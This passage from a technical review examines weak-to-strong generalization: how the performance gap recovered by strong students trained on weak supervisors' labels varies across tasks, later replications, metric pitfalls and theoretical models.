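To measure how much accuracy the students lost this way, the researchers stopped training when accuracy on correct labels was highest. Compared with training to the end, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. This ideal stopping rule can't be used in practice because it needs the correct labels. For language tasks, the researchers also tested a usable rule based on accuracy on held-out weak labels, which gave a PGR 10 points lower than the ideal rule. The gains may be slightly overstated,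 since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

Overfitting accounts for much of the shortfall on language tasks but little of it on reward modelling, where ideal stopping raises PGR only from about 10% to about 15%. On language tasks with large gaps between supervisor and student, ideal stopping added 15 points to plain finetuning but only about 5 points to training with the confidence loss. The confidence loss had apparently already prevented most of the harm from overfitting.

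Overfitting to weak labels has remained a problem in later work. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, attribute it to strong models' ability to fit wrong labels. They add that filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so the student generalises badly to hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions. On two mathematical benchmarks, it achieved significantly higher PGR than plain finetuning, and some models reached 100%.

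### How much the student copies

Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer, measures copying more directly. On yes-or-no tasks it has a simple relationship with accuracy. Let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $a_r$ the agreement on examples that the supervisor gets right, and $a_m$ the agreement on examples that it gets wrong. A student that disagrees with a wrong yes-or-no answer is automatically right, so

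$$\text{student accuracy} = w\,a_r + (1-w)(1-a_m)$$

The table applies this to a supervisor that is 70% accurate, a ceiling of 90% and a student that matches 95% of the supervisor's correct answers.

| Share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student copies | Student accuracy | Overall agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.5% | 96.5% | −18% |
| 70% | 75.5% | 87.5% | 28% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 58% |
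| 40% | 84.5% | 78.5% | 73% |

Burns and colleagues found that, under plain finetuning, student-supervisor agreement was consistently high on all three tasks and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly by reducing this copying. In a handful of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, this happens only if the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes, as in the last row of the table.

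Unexpectedly, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit the labels and the training objective rewarded them for doing so. Burns and colleagues conclude that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) supports the general idea with an error bound in which a student improves on its supervisor when it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without making additional ones.

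Less copying by larger students would explain why PGR rises with student size on language tasks, but it is evidently not enough on its own to raise PGR. Overall agreement with the supervisor also falls with student size on chess, where PGR falls, and on reward modelling, where PGR hardly changes.

### The kind of mistake matters

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes, and Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained simple classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal activations for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor classifiers could use only some of the activations, while the student classifiers could use more, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly. These students scored little better than their supervisors.

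The researchers then trained students on correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. These students were much more accurate than their labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to one original supervisor's labels. The students reached about that supervisor's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

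With full finetuning on the language tasks, PGR also varied greatly between sets of weak labels with identical accuracy. When the errors were on the longest examples, an easy pattern to spot, students overfitted to the labels much faster than to a real supervisor's.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", so that copying it required almost no learning. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under plain finetuning and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, although the loss still helped on some tasks. The students' PGR had depended on their supervisors' mistakes being hard to imitate, which might not be true for future models that predict human mistakes well.

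### Making the task easier to find

The other explanation that Burns and colleagues explored is *salience*, or how prominently a pretrained model already represents the task. If the task is salient, a few imperfect labels may be enough for the model to identify it. Otherwise, the model may learn the supervisor's habits just as easily as the task.

The researchers tried generative finetuning on reward modelling, in which a model practises predicting the text of its training data without any labels. The text was the ChatGPT conversations with all their candidate answers, good and bad, but without the human ratings. This improved the students, but it also improved the models trained on correct labels, which set the ceiling. Measured against that higher ceiling, the performance gap recovered (PGR) still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. With ideal early stopping as well, it reached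 30% to 40%, comparable to some of the chess and language results. The gain may be partly artificial, because some of the candidate answers came from people or from stronger models and may have carried information that the student wouldn't otherwise have had.

Another experiment suggests that finetuning on weak labels makes a task more salient to the model. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on correct labels for some of the language tasks. The probe averaged 72% accuracy on the original model, and finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When the researchers first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap between those two scores. The weakly supervised model's activations contained more accurate information than its answers showed.

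### Why the trends differ

The largest models could already readily use the abilities that the language tasks need. On seven of these tasks, Burns and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt instead of finetuning the model. Most models did poorly, but on many of the tasks the largest came close to the accuracy they reached when finetuned on correct labels. If the weak labels only have to indicate which ability to use, PGR should rise with the size of the student, as it did. This doesn't explain the chess results, because larger models also solved more puzzles without finetuning, yet PGR fell.

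The number of possible answers may account for some of that difference. When a larger student disagrees with a supervisor's wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, it is right by default, but on a chess puzzle it may play another wrong move. However, reward modelling is also a choice between two options, and its PGR stayed near 10%, so the number of possible answers can't explain all three trends.

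Chess finetuning also seems to teach a level of play along with the task. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct moves for easy puzzles only, the models improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did no better than without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, by contrast, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. A small supervisor's correct labels are probably mostly for easy puzzles, so even these labels may teach a strong student to play more weakly.

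For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues suggest that the comparison task may not be salient, or prominently represented, in pretrained models. The improvement from generative finetuning supports this, but the explanation is hard to test because nobody had a way to measure salience independently of the results. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience, and the reason for the difference between language tasks and reward modelling, among their open questions. More than a year later, *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) still described the mechanisms as poorly understood. In one of its mathematical models, the student learns easy features of the task from its teacher and gets the harder ones from its own pretraining. PGR would then depend on how much of the task the student's pretraining had covered, which is close to the salience explanation.

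The experiments can't separate these explanations because the three tasks differ in several ways at once. Language students trained for at most two passes through the data, with probabilities as labels and early stopping. Chess students trained for five passes, with single moves as labels and no early stopping. Reward-modelling students trained for one pass, also without early stopping. Since overfitting gets worse as the gap between supervisor and student widens, the longer training on chess may partly explain why PGR fell there as students grew. Training the chess students for fewer passes, or the language students for more, would test this, but the paper reports neither.

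## Do later experiments on other models find the same trend?

Later experiments only partly reproduce the original trends. On OpenAI's language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the student and fell as the supervisor shrank. In the later experiments, both trends vary by dataset, and most of the results come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Many of the gaps are only a few points wide, so some of the apparent trends come from dividing by a small gap when calculating PGR.

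### One pair, many tasks

In EleutherAI's replication, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, and PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that the group kept. One pair of models can't show a trend, but the result shows that students can consistently beat their supervisors outside OpenAI's own models.

The confidence loss, which lets a student's predictions depart from its supervisor's labels, made little difference at this size, and other changes did no better. In one of these, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. Dropping the 10% of examples on which a simple classifier disagreed most with the supervisor gave worse results than plain training.

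EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks. Alternatively, these changes may all rely on the strong model's existing tendencies, so they fail together when those tendencies can't improve results any further. The group also warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

The confidence loss did no better on open-ended answers. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B supervised Qwen2.5-7B, and a GPT-4 judge compared the student's answers with those of a reference model. The student's average win rate was 35.2% before this training. It fell to 23.4% with plain training on the weak model's answers and to 25.3% with the confidence loss.

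### Weaker supervisors, same student

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, repeated OpenAI's image experiment with supervisors of varying strength, which they made by retraining the final layer of AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, for different numbers of steps. Each supervisor labelled images for the same student, a classifier on top of a much stronger network. The student's ceiling accuracy was about 74%. PGR was substantial when the supervisor's accuracy was close to that ceiling and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

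The ceiling stayed fixed, so the student's accuracy must have fallen too. These supervisors differed only in how long their last layer had trained, so their mistakes may not resemble a smaller network's.

Liu and Alahi responded by replacing the general supervisor with eight specialists, each responsible for 125 of the 1,000 image classes. The student's latest guess determined which specialist labelled an image, and training skipped labels that looked inconsistent with the student's predictions. PGR was more than 15% higher than with a single supervisor.

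More recent results on language models are less uniform. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested all 15 weak-to-strong pairings of six open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from QuaRTz, which covers how one quantity affects another, and ARC, which covers school science. In one version, they divided the questions at random. In another, the supervisor learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones for the student, and both took a test of hard questions.

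They mainly study a method that combines several weak supervisors, but they also report accuracies, averaged over three runs, for ordinary students with one supervisor. The table shows the PGR calculated from those accuracies for the 2.8-billion-parameter student.

| Supervisor's parameters | QuaRTz, random split | QuaRTz, easy to hard | ARC, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −41% | 21% | −59% |
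| 1 billion | −5% | 21% | 36% |
| 410 million | −17% | 18% | 40% |
| 160 million | 0% | 8% | 60% |
| 70 million | 3% | 0% | 60% |

In the easy-to-hard column, PGR stays at about 20% for the larger supervisors and drops to zero for the smallest, which agrees with OpenAI's language results. On ARC, PGR rises as the supervisor shrinks, because the supervisor's accuracy, which sets the floor, falls much further than the student's. The supervisor's accuracy falls from 33.4% to 24.6%, about what guessing achieves with four options, while the student's falls only from 32.4% to 30.9%.

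A supervisor that guesses can't teach the student which answers are right, so most of the student's 30.9% probably comes from its pretraining. But PGR counts everything above the supervisor's score as recovered. A PGR of 60% from a near-random supervisor is therefore weak evidence that the supervision worked.

In the random QuaRTz split, three of the five students did worse than their supervisors. Differences in training may explain why EleutherAI's results were consistently positive. Agrawal and colleagues trained for five passes on the supervisor's chosen answers, while EleutherAI trained for at most three, used probabilities as labels and stopped early. Training longer, and on chosen answers rather than probabilities, gives a student more opportunity to learn its supervisor's mistakes.

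A comparison across model families also suggests that the supervisor's quality sometimes matters little. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, separately supervised Qwen2.5-7B. After standard preference training, the Qwen supervisor won about 38% of its comparisons with the reference model and the Llama supervisor about 31%. With the paper's own method, their students reached 52.7% and 51.7%, a difference of only one point.

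### Larger students, same supervisor

The Pythia results also cover this case. The next table keeps the 410-million-parameter supervisor fixed and varies the student.

| Student's parameters | QuaRTz, random split | QuaRTz, easy to hard | ARC, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −75% | −7% | 34% |
| 1.4 billion | −36% | 18% | 49% |
| 2.8 billion | −17% | 18% | 40% |

PGR rises in the first column, rises and then levels off in the second, and goes up and down in the third. The steepest rise, in the random QuaRTz split, is also the least encouraging result. As the students grew, their accuracy barely changed (56.2%, 56.3% and 55.7%) and stayed below their supervisor's. The ceiling rose from 63.4% to 73.4%, so the students' shortfall from it grew from 7.1 points to 17.6.

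Comparisons are difficult partly because parameter counts are a poor measure of the gap between weak and strong models. In a separate experiment on SciQ science questions, Agrawal and colleagues used models from the GPT-2 family and Qwen-1.8B. GPT-2-xl and Qwen-1.8B are similar in size, but Qwen-1.8B reached a much higher ceiling and recovered a smaller share of its gap. They conclude that capability separates weak models from strong ones better than size does. A sweep that mixes model families can therefore produce a bend in the PGR curve where the family changes.

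The SciQ experiment also tested a method for improving supervision when the student is much stronger than its supervisor. The method trains several copies of the weak model in turn, each concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. This made the supervision more accurate, but students did not improve on hard questions when the smallest GPT-2 supervised GPT-2-xl or larger models. PGR for those pairs was not necessarily zero, because the result only measures what combining supervisors added.

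*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) varies student size under a fixed teacher at an earlier stage, during pretraining. The students learn from ordinary text and, at the same time, from the probabilities a teacher model gives to each possible next word. All the models in this comparison trained on 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The table shows the percentage improvement in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, over the same student trained without a teacher. A negative number means the student did worse with the teacher.

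| Student's parameters | 0.7-billion teacher | 1.7-billion teacher | 3.8-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | −0.3% | | |
| 3.8 billion | −1.8% | −0.3% | |
| 8.0 billion | −3.2% | −1.9% | −0.6% |

These figures are for held-out text from the same source as the training data. Every smaller teacher made the student worse at predicting this text, and the harm grew as the student got larger or the teacher got smaller. On text from 11 other sources, the same 8-billion-parameter student improved by 1.4%, 3.4% and 4.8% with the three teachers, and its accuracy on 15 benchmarks changed by −0.3%, 0.6% and 1.8%.

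Unlike in weak-to-strong finetuning, the student in the pretraining experiment also sees correct data. The student trained without a teacher learns only from correct data, so it serves as the strong ceiling. Its perplexity was 9.0, compared with 14.9 for the smallest teacher. A student 3.2% worse than the ceiling has still recovered about 95% of that gap, even though the teacher harmed it. A high recovered fraction is not very informative here because most of the recovery came from the correct data.

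The weight that training put on the teacher also matters. Lu and Liu tried several weights and kept the best, which was 0.2 for each teacher smaller than the 8-billion-parameter student. That was the lowest weight they tried, so a lower one might have done less harm, and a weight of zero would have done none.

### Pairs in which both models grow

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports that students gained more from supervisors closer to their own size and that larger students gained more than smaller ones, two results that seem to conflict. In the method tested, the weak model writes answers by favouring words that became more likely during its own preference training, and the strong model learns from those answers. The method raised the average win rate from 35.2% to 52.7% for Qwen2.5-7B under a 3-billion-parameter supervisor, and from 26.5% to 41.6% for Llama 3 8B.

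The first finding comes from comparing a 7-billion-parameter supervisor with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, both teaching a 7-billion-parameter student. The pair closer in size gained more, in line with OpenAI's language and chess results. For the second, a 3-billion-parameter model teaching a 7-billion-parameter one gained more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model teaching a 3-billion-parameter one. The size ratios are similar, at 2.3 and 2.0, but both models are larger in the pair that gained more, so the extra gain could come from the better supervisor.

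The two findings are therefore compatible. Isolating the effect of student size would require the 1.5-billion-parameter model to supervise both the 3-billion-parameter and the 7-billion-parameter student. Calculating a PGR would still require a ceiling, because the reported gains are measured from each student's own starting win rate. A larger gain may still be a smaller share of the gain the larger student could have made.

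### More pretraining at the same size

A strong model can also become more capable than its supervisor by training longer, without getting larger. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated hundreds of checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, while those from later ones succeeded. The researchers describe this as a phase transition, meaning that the ability emerges partway through pretraining.

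Weak-to-strong performance also correlated with how linearly a model represented concepts in its activations. This resembles OpenAI's salience explanation, in which weak labels work if the student already represents the task clearly. Performance and linearity both develop during pretraining, so the correlation doesn't establish whether one causes the other.

Yao and colleagues define success as the student having a lower error than its supervisor. Even a student whose error fell smoothly would go from failure to success at a single point, so this "transition" is not by itself evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

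The finding still matters for extrapolation. If PGR stays near or below zero until pretraining has covered enough of a task, it may rise steeply among small or briefly trained students, then stop rising once they pass that stage. The levelling off in the easy-to-hard QuaRTz column would fit this pattern, but with only three students it could be noise.

### Why small gaps distort PGR

A narrow gap magnifies real losses as well as measurement errors. Suppose a supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling is 71.5% and the student scores 66.7%. The student is 3.3 points below the supervisor and the gap is 1.5 points, so PGR is −220%. With a 20-point gap, the same loss would give −16.5%.

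The effect of measurement error can be worked out exactly for small errors. Let $f$ be PGR and $G$ the gap, and let $\delta_s$, $\delta_w$ and $\delta_c$ be the errors in the student's, supervisor's and ceiling's scores. The error in PGR is then approximately

$$\delta f \approx \frac{\delta_s - (1-f)\,\delta_w - f\,\delta_c}{G}$$

Errors in the supervisor's, student's and ceiling scores are all divided by the gap. When PGR is near zero, an error in the supervisor's score affects it as much as an error in the student's, and an error in the ceiling hardly matters. When PGR is near 100%, an error in the ceiling affects it as much as an error in the student's score, and an error in the supervisor's hardly matters.

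In the Pythia results on ARC, the 1.4-billion-parameter supervisor and the 2.8-billion-parameter student's ceiling are 1.7 points apart, and each of the three scores used to calculate the PGR has a standard error between 0.26 and 0.44 points. If those errors are independent, the PGR of −59% has a standard error of about 44 percentage points. For the 70-million-parameter supervisor, the gap is 10.6 points and the standard error is only about 1 percentage point. A graph without error bars would give both results equal prominence.

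Ratios with a tiny denominator also distort averages. If a student has a PGR of 50% on ten datasets and −220% on an eleventh, its mean PGR is about 25%, while its median is still 50%. In one comparison of its classifiers, EleutherAI cut extreme values off a graph, which makes the remaining points readable but hides how much the fraction can vary.

### When the ceiling isn't a ceiling

PGR assumes that the strong model trained on correct labels does better than the weak supervisor and at least as well as the student. Neither assumption always holds. The table gives four cases from Agrawal and colleagues. The first uses their combined supervisors, and the others use single supervisors.

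| Supervisor, student and test | Supervisor | Student | "Ceiling" | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, elementary mathematics | 73.28% | 76.19% | 75.66% | 122% |
| Pythia 70M, Pythia 160M, hard QuaRTz questions | 48.00% | 49.11% | 47.11% | −125% |
| Pythia 70M, Pythia 160M, ARC, random split | 25.31% | 24.46% | 24.12% | 71% |
| Pythia 70M, Pythia 410M, hard ARC questions | 22.50% | 17.06% | 19.28% | 169% |

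In the first row the student beats its ceiling, so PGR exceeds 100%. This happened because the estimated ceiling understated the student's ability. The ceiling model trained on correct answers to one set of mathematics questions and was tested on another, so correct labels were not guaranteed to produce the best score.

A ceiling can also come out too low on an ordinary test. The ceiling model is usually finetuned on a limited number of examples, and another run might do better. The weak supervisor has often learned from a separate set of correct labels, and may pass on something the ceiling model never saw. In the SciQ experiment, GPT-2-large also closed more than 100% of the gap when combined GPT-2-medium models supervised it. Agrawal and colleagues present this as evidence that full recovery is achievable, but it is equally a reason to check the ceiling.

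In the remaining rows, the ceiling scores below the supervisor, so the gap is negative and the sign of the fraction is reversed. In the second row, the student beats both other models but has a PGR of −125%. In the third, it does worse than its supervisor but has a PGR of 71%. In the fourth, it does worse than both but has a PGR of 169%, the highest in the table. These Pythia scores are around or below chance, so the differences may be mostly noise, and no PGR computed from them is meaningful.

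When a method improves the supervisor, PGR depends on which supervisor is used as the floor. On ARC, a single Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.02% and the combined version 57.04%. A Qwen2.5-7B student supervised by the combined version reached 58.70%, with a ceiling of 59.39%. Its PGR is 87% with the single supervisor as the floor, which measures the whole method, and 71% with the combined one, which measures only the step from supervisor to student. Two studies could therefore report these different figures for identical results.

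### Trends across gaps of different widths

Even with exact scores and a true ceiling, PGR can rise or fall just because the gap changes. If a student always scores 3 points above its supervisor, PGR falls from 60% to 15% as the gap widens from 5 to 20 points. If the student always scores 3 points below, PGR rises from −60% to −15% over the same range, which looks like an improvement.

The random QuaRTz split comes close to the second case. With the 410-million-parameter supervisor, the three students scored 3.1, 3.3 and 2.6 points below it, while the gaps grew from 4.1 to 9.2 to 15.1 points. The growing gaps account for most of the rise in PGR from −75% to −17%. They can't explain the rise in OpenAI's language results, where PGR was usually positive. For a positive PGR to rise with student size, the gains in accuracy must have grown faster than the gaps.

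Leaving out narrow gaps removes the most extreme values, but it also removes the pairs in which the supervisor is nearly as good as the student, so any trend then describes only wide gaps. A fixed cutoff also removes different datasets at different model sizes, because gaps widen as students grow. The averages for small and large students may then cover different tasks.

For larger students under a fixed supervisor, the accuracy gained per point of increase in the ceiling is a steadier measure, because it doesn't depend on the supervisor's score and the change in the ceiling is usually much larger than the narrowest gap. With a 410-million-parameter supervisor, moving from the 1-billion-parameter to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia student raised the ceiling on hard QuaRTz questions by 14.3 points and the student's accuracy by 3.8, or 26% of the increase. On ARC, the student gained 46% of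 a 4.9-point increase. On the random QuaRTz split, it lost half a point while the ceiling rose by 10. In each case, accuracy would have had to rise as much as the ceiling to keep the shortfall constant.

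## What does theory predict for the fraction as the gap widens?

Theory predicts that the fraction can fall, stay level or rise as the gap widens, depending on why the supervisor is weak and what the student learned in pretraining. Theorists replace the language models with simpler ones for which they can calculate how much of a supervisor's error its student inherits. If the supervisor is too small for the task, the fraction falls as the supervisor shrinks. If the supervisor's mistakes come from noise in its training data, the fraction can stay level. If the student's pretraining already covers most of the task, the fraction can rise.

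In most of these results, error is the average squared difference between a prediction and the correct value, so PGR is the supervisor's error minus the student's, divided by the supervisor's error minus the ceiling's.

### Misfit and the size of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's gain to its *misfit*, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. They prove that

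$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}$$

The student therefore beats its supervisor by at least the misfit, which is the amount by which the student fails to copy the supervisor. Researchers can measure misfit without correct labels because it compares the two models only with each other.

The proof assumes squared error and unlimited weakly labelled data. It also assumes that the student picks the best fit to the weak labels from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The correct function must be in that set. Finetuning only the last layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition. The supervisor can be any function.

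The argument is geometric. Each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their functions.

1. Training picks the point in the student's set that is closest to the supervisor.
2. A straight line from this point to the correct function stays inside the set, because the set is convex.
3. No point on the line is closer to the supervisor than the student is, so the line can't start out towards the supervisor. The angle at the student, between the supervisor and the correct function, is therefore at least 90 degrees.
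4. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the other two squares. Here the longest side is the supervisor's distance from the correct function, and the other two squares are the student's error and the misfit.

If the student can use any linear combination of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

Since the student's set contains the correct function, the ceiling's error is zero and the gap is simply the supervisor's error. This gives

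$$\text{PGR} \ge \frac{\text{misfit}}{\text{gap}}$$

With a supervisor error of 0.2 and a misfit of 0.1, the student recovers at least half of the gap. If the supervisor's error rises to 0.4, the misfit has to reach 0.2 to guarantee the same fraction. The inequality doesn't determine whether the misfit will grow that much, and the student is trained on weak labels to minimise it.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can't represent the task exactly and sees a limited number of weak labels. This version adds two error terms. The first grows with the square root of the ceiling's error, so a ceiling error of 0.01 could cancel a misfit of 0.1, depending on a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The guarantee is therefore weak on tasks where even the ceiling makes many mistakes. The second term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it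 takes 16 times as many labels.

Language models output probabilities and are usually trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses classification with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It shows that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. The student may do better or worse than the supervisor, so disagreement limits the gain without guaranteeing one. If the gap doubles, recovering the same fraction takes twice the gain, which requires at least four times the minimum disagreement.

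### A supervisor that is too small

The clearest prediction of a falling fraction comes from *random-feature models*. These are two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training only adjusts how much each first-layer neuron counts towards the output. A model's strength here means its number of neurons.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small random-feature model as the supervisor and a much wider one as the student. The supervisor learns from unlimited correct data, so all its errors come from its small size. The student starts with all its trainable weights at zero and learns only from the supervisor's labels.

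The student learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. By training time $t$, it has copied a share $1 - e^{-\psi t}$ of each pattern, where $\psi$ measures how strongly the student's features represent that pattern. Suppose $\psi$ is 1 for the pattern that makes up the task and 0.01 for the supervisor's mistakes. At $t = 5$ the student has copied 99% of the task and only 5% of the mistakes. At $t = 500$ it has copied at least 99% of both. The gain therefore depends on stopping early, and a student that trains indefinitely ends up with a PGR of 0.

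Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how large the gain can be. If the errors are scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's error at the right stopping time is proportional to the square of the supervisor's. Writing $e$ for the supervisor's error and $ce^2$ for the student's, and taking the ceiling's error as zero,

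$$\text{PGR} = \frac{e - ce^2}{e} = 1 - ce$$

The fraction (PGR) falls as the supervisor gets worse. For example, suppose inputs have 100 dimensions and the task is of the simplest non-constant kind. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives a supervisor with 1,000 neurons an error of about 0.1 and its student about 0.01, so PGR is 0.90. With 316 neurons, the errors are about 0.32 and 0.10, and PGR drops to 0.68.

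Medvedev and colleagues had already proved that the student's error can't be less than three quarters of the supervisor's squared. Their exact minimum is

$$\tfrac14\left(\sqrt{1+3e}-\sqrt{1-e}\right)^2$$

Geometry also explains this limit. Training that starts from zero can only shrink the patterns in the supervisor's labels, so the student stays inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the supervisor's function. The formula gives the squared distance from the correct function to the nearest point in that ball. The table compares this limit with a student whose error is exactly the square of its supervisor's.

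| Supervisor's error | Student's error if it is the square | PGR | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.034 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.126 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.488 | 0.39 |

When the ceiling error is zero, the student's error equals the shortfall. Doubling the supervisor's error from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the shortfall, which would only double if the fraction stayed constant.

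Once the student is wide enough to learn the task, widening it further changes neither the gap nor the PGR. The gap widens if the supervisor shrinks or the task gets harder for it. In both cases the supervisor's error moves towards 1 and the highest possible PGR towards 0. If the model applied to human supervisors, the same would happen as the work they supervise got harder.

The quadratic result requires a task with a single level of complexity, a supervisor large enough to learn some of it, an infinitely wide student, and training that stops at the right time. Oliveira and Paquette derive their formulas for an idealised network with normally distributed features and assume that the real one behaves the same way in high dimensions, an assumption their simulations support. If a task mixes simple and complex components, each may need a different stopping time. The student's error can then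 shrink more slowly than the square of the supervisor's, which makes PGR lower than the table suggests.

### A supervisor that learned from noisy data

*Discrepancies are Virtue* assumes instead that both models are capable of the task and that the supervisor errs because its training labels are noisy. The student inherits the supervisor's errors in the features they share and averages out most of the others. If the supervisor learned from $n$ noisy labels and the student from $N$ weak ones, their errors are proportional to

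$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{d_w}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{student: } \frac{d_{s\wedge w}}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w - d_{s\wedge w}}{n}$$

Here $d_w$ and $d_s$ are the numbers of dimensions that the supervisor and the student use for the task, and $d_{s\wedge w}$ measures how much these overlap. The paper's example is recognising a car's brand. If the supervisor goes by the car's shape and the student by the logo, the supervisor's mistakes about shapes act like random noise for the student.

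With many weak labels, the student's second term and the ceiling's error both become negligible, which leaves

$$\text{PGR} \approx 1 - \frac{d_{s\wedge w}}{d_w}$$

A student that shares 10 of its supervisor's 100 dimensions recovers about 0.9 of the gap, and one that shares 50 recovers about 0.5. These fractions don't depend on how many labels the supervisor learned from. Halving the number of labels doubles the supervisor's error and the gap, so the part the student fails to recover also doubles.

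Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, examine how fast the errors fall as the training data grows. Their models are random-feature models with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights so that the model doesn't fit noise. The question is whether the student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's, which would give it a better *scaling law*. The answer depends on how well the supervisor was tuned:

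- If the supervisor has the best possible penalty and size, the student can't improve on its scaling law.
- If the supervisor is badly tuned and its error comes mostly from noise, a student with the right penalty and size always can.
- If the supervisor is badly tuned and its error comes mostly from being too simple or too heavily penalised, the student can in some settings.

In the most favourable cases, the student's error falls at the best rate any method could guarantee, even when the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all. Ildiz and colleagues had earlier found that, in linear regression without a penalty, training on another model's labels could reduce the error but not improve the scaling law.

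If the supervisor's and student's errors fall at the same rate, PGR settles at a constant. If the student's error falls faster, PGR approaches 1. For example, if the supervisor's error is $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ training examples, the student's is $n^{-1/2}$ and the ceiling's is negligible, PGR is 0.90 at 10,000 examples and 0.97 at a million. Less data for the supervisor means a wider gap, so here too PGR falls as the gap widens. Because the improvement depends on a badly tuned supervisor, tuning the supervisor properly might be an easier way to get some of it.

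Moniri and Hassani also find that tuning matters, and they separate three ways in which a student can gain.

In plain ridge regression, a student can outperform a supervisor whose penalty was too small, but not one whose penalty was too large. The best penalty equals the noise variance times the number of input dimensions per training example. With a noise variance of 0.5, 400 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the best penalty is 0.2, so a student can improve on a supervisor trained with a penalty of 0.05 but not on one trained with 0.3. If the student has more examples than dimensions, any sufficiently small penalty of its own works. If it has fewer, its penalty must fall within a certain range, and there may be no penalty that works.

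A student can also beat a supervisor, even a perfectly tuned one, if the student's penalty suits the task better, restraining irrelevant features more than relevant ones. Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining or a better-suited architecture could provide this advantage.

The remaining way is the one described earlier, in which the student's pretraining supplies the hard features that its supervisor lacks.

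The gain from correcting a supervisor's penalty depends on how badly the supervisor was tuned, and a more capable student can increase it only up to a point. The two advantages from pretraining can grow as students improve, so they are more likely to explain why PGR rose with student size on OpenAI's language tasks.

### Too many weak labels

Too many weak labels can hurt a student, as can too few. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show this for linear regression without any penalty or early stopping, where supervisor and student are equally large. The supervisor's labels follow its own coefficients exactly, so if both models have 1,000 coefficients, the student can solve for the supervisor's from 1,000 independent examples. It then copies the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes.

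With fewer examples, the student can't fully reconstruct the supervisor. What it misses may be mostly noise or mostly useful signal, depending on the number of labels, the noise level and how input variation is spread across dimensions. Depending on the case, the student gains with any number of labels below the number of coefficients, only within an intermediate range, or only within two separate ranges.

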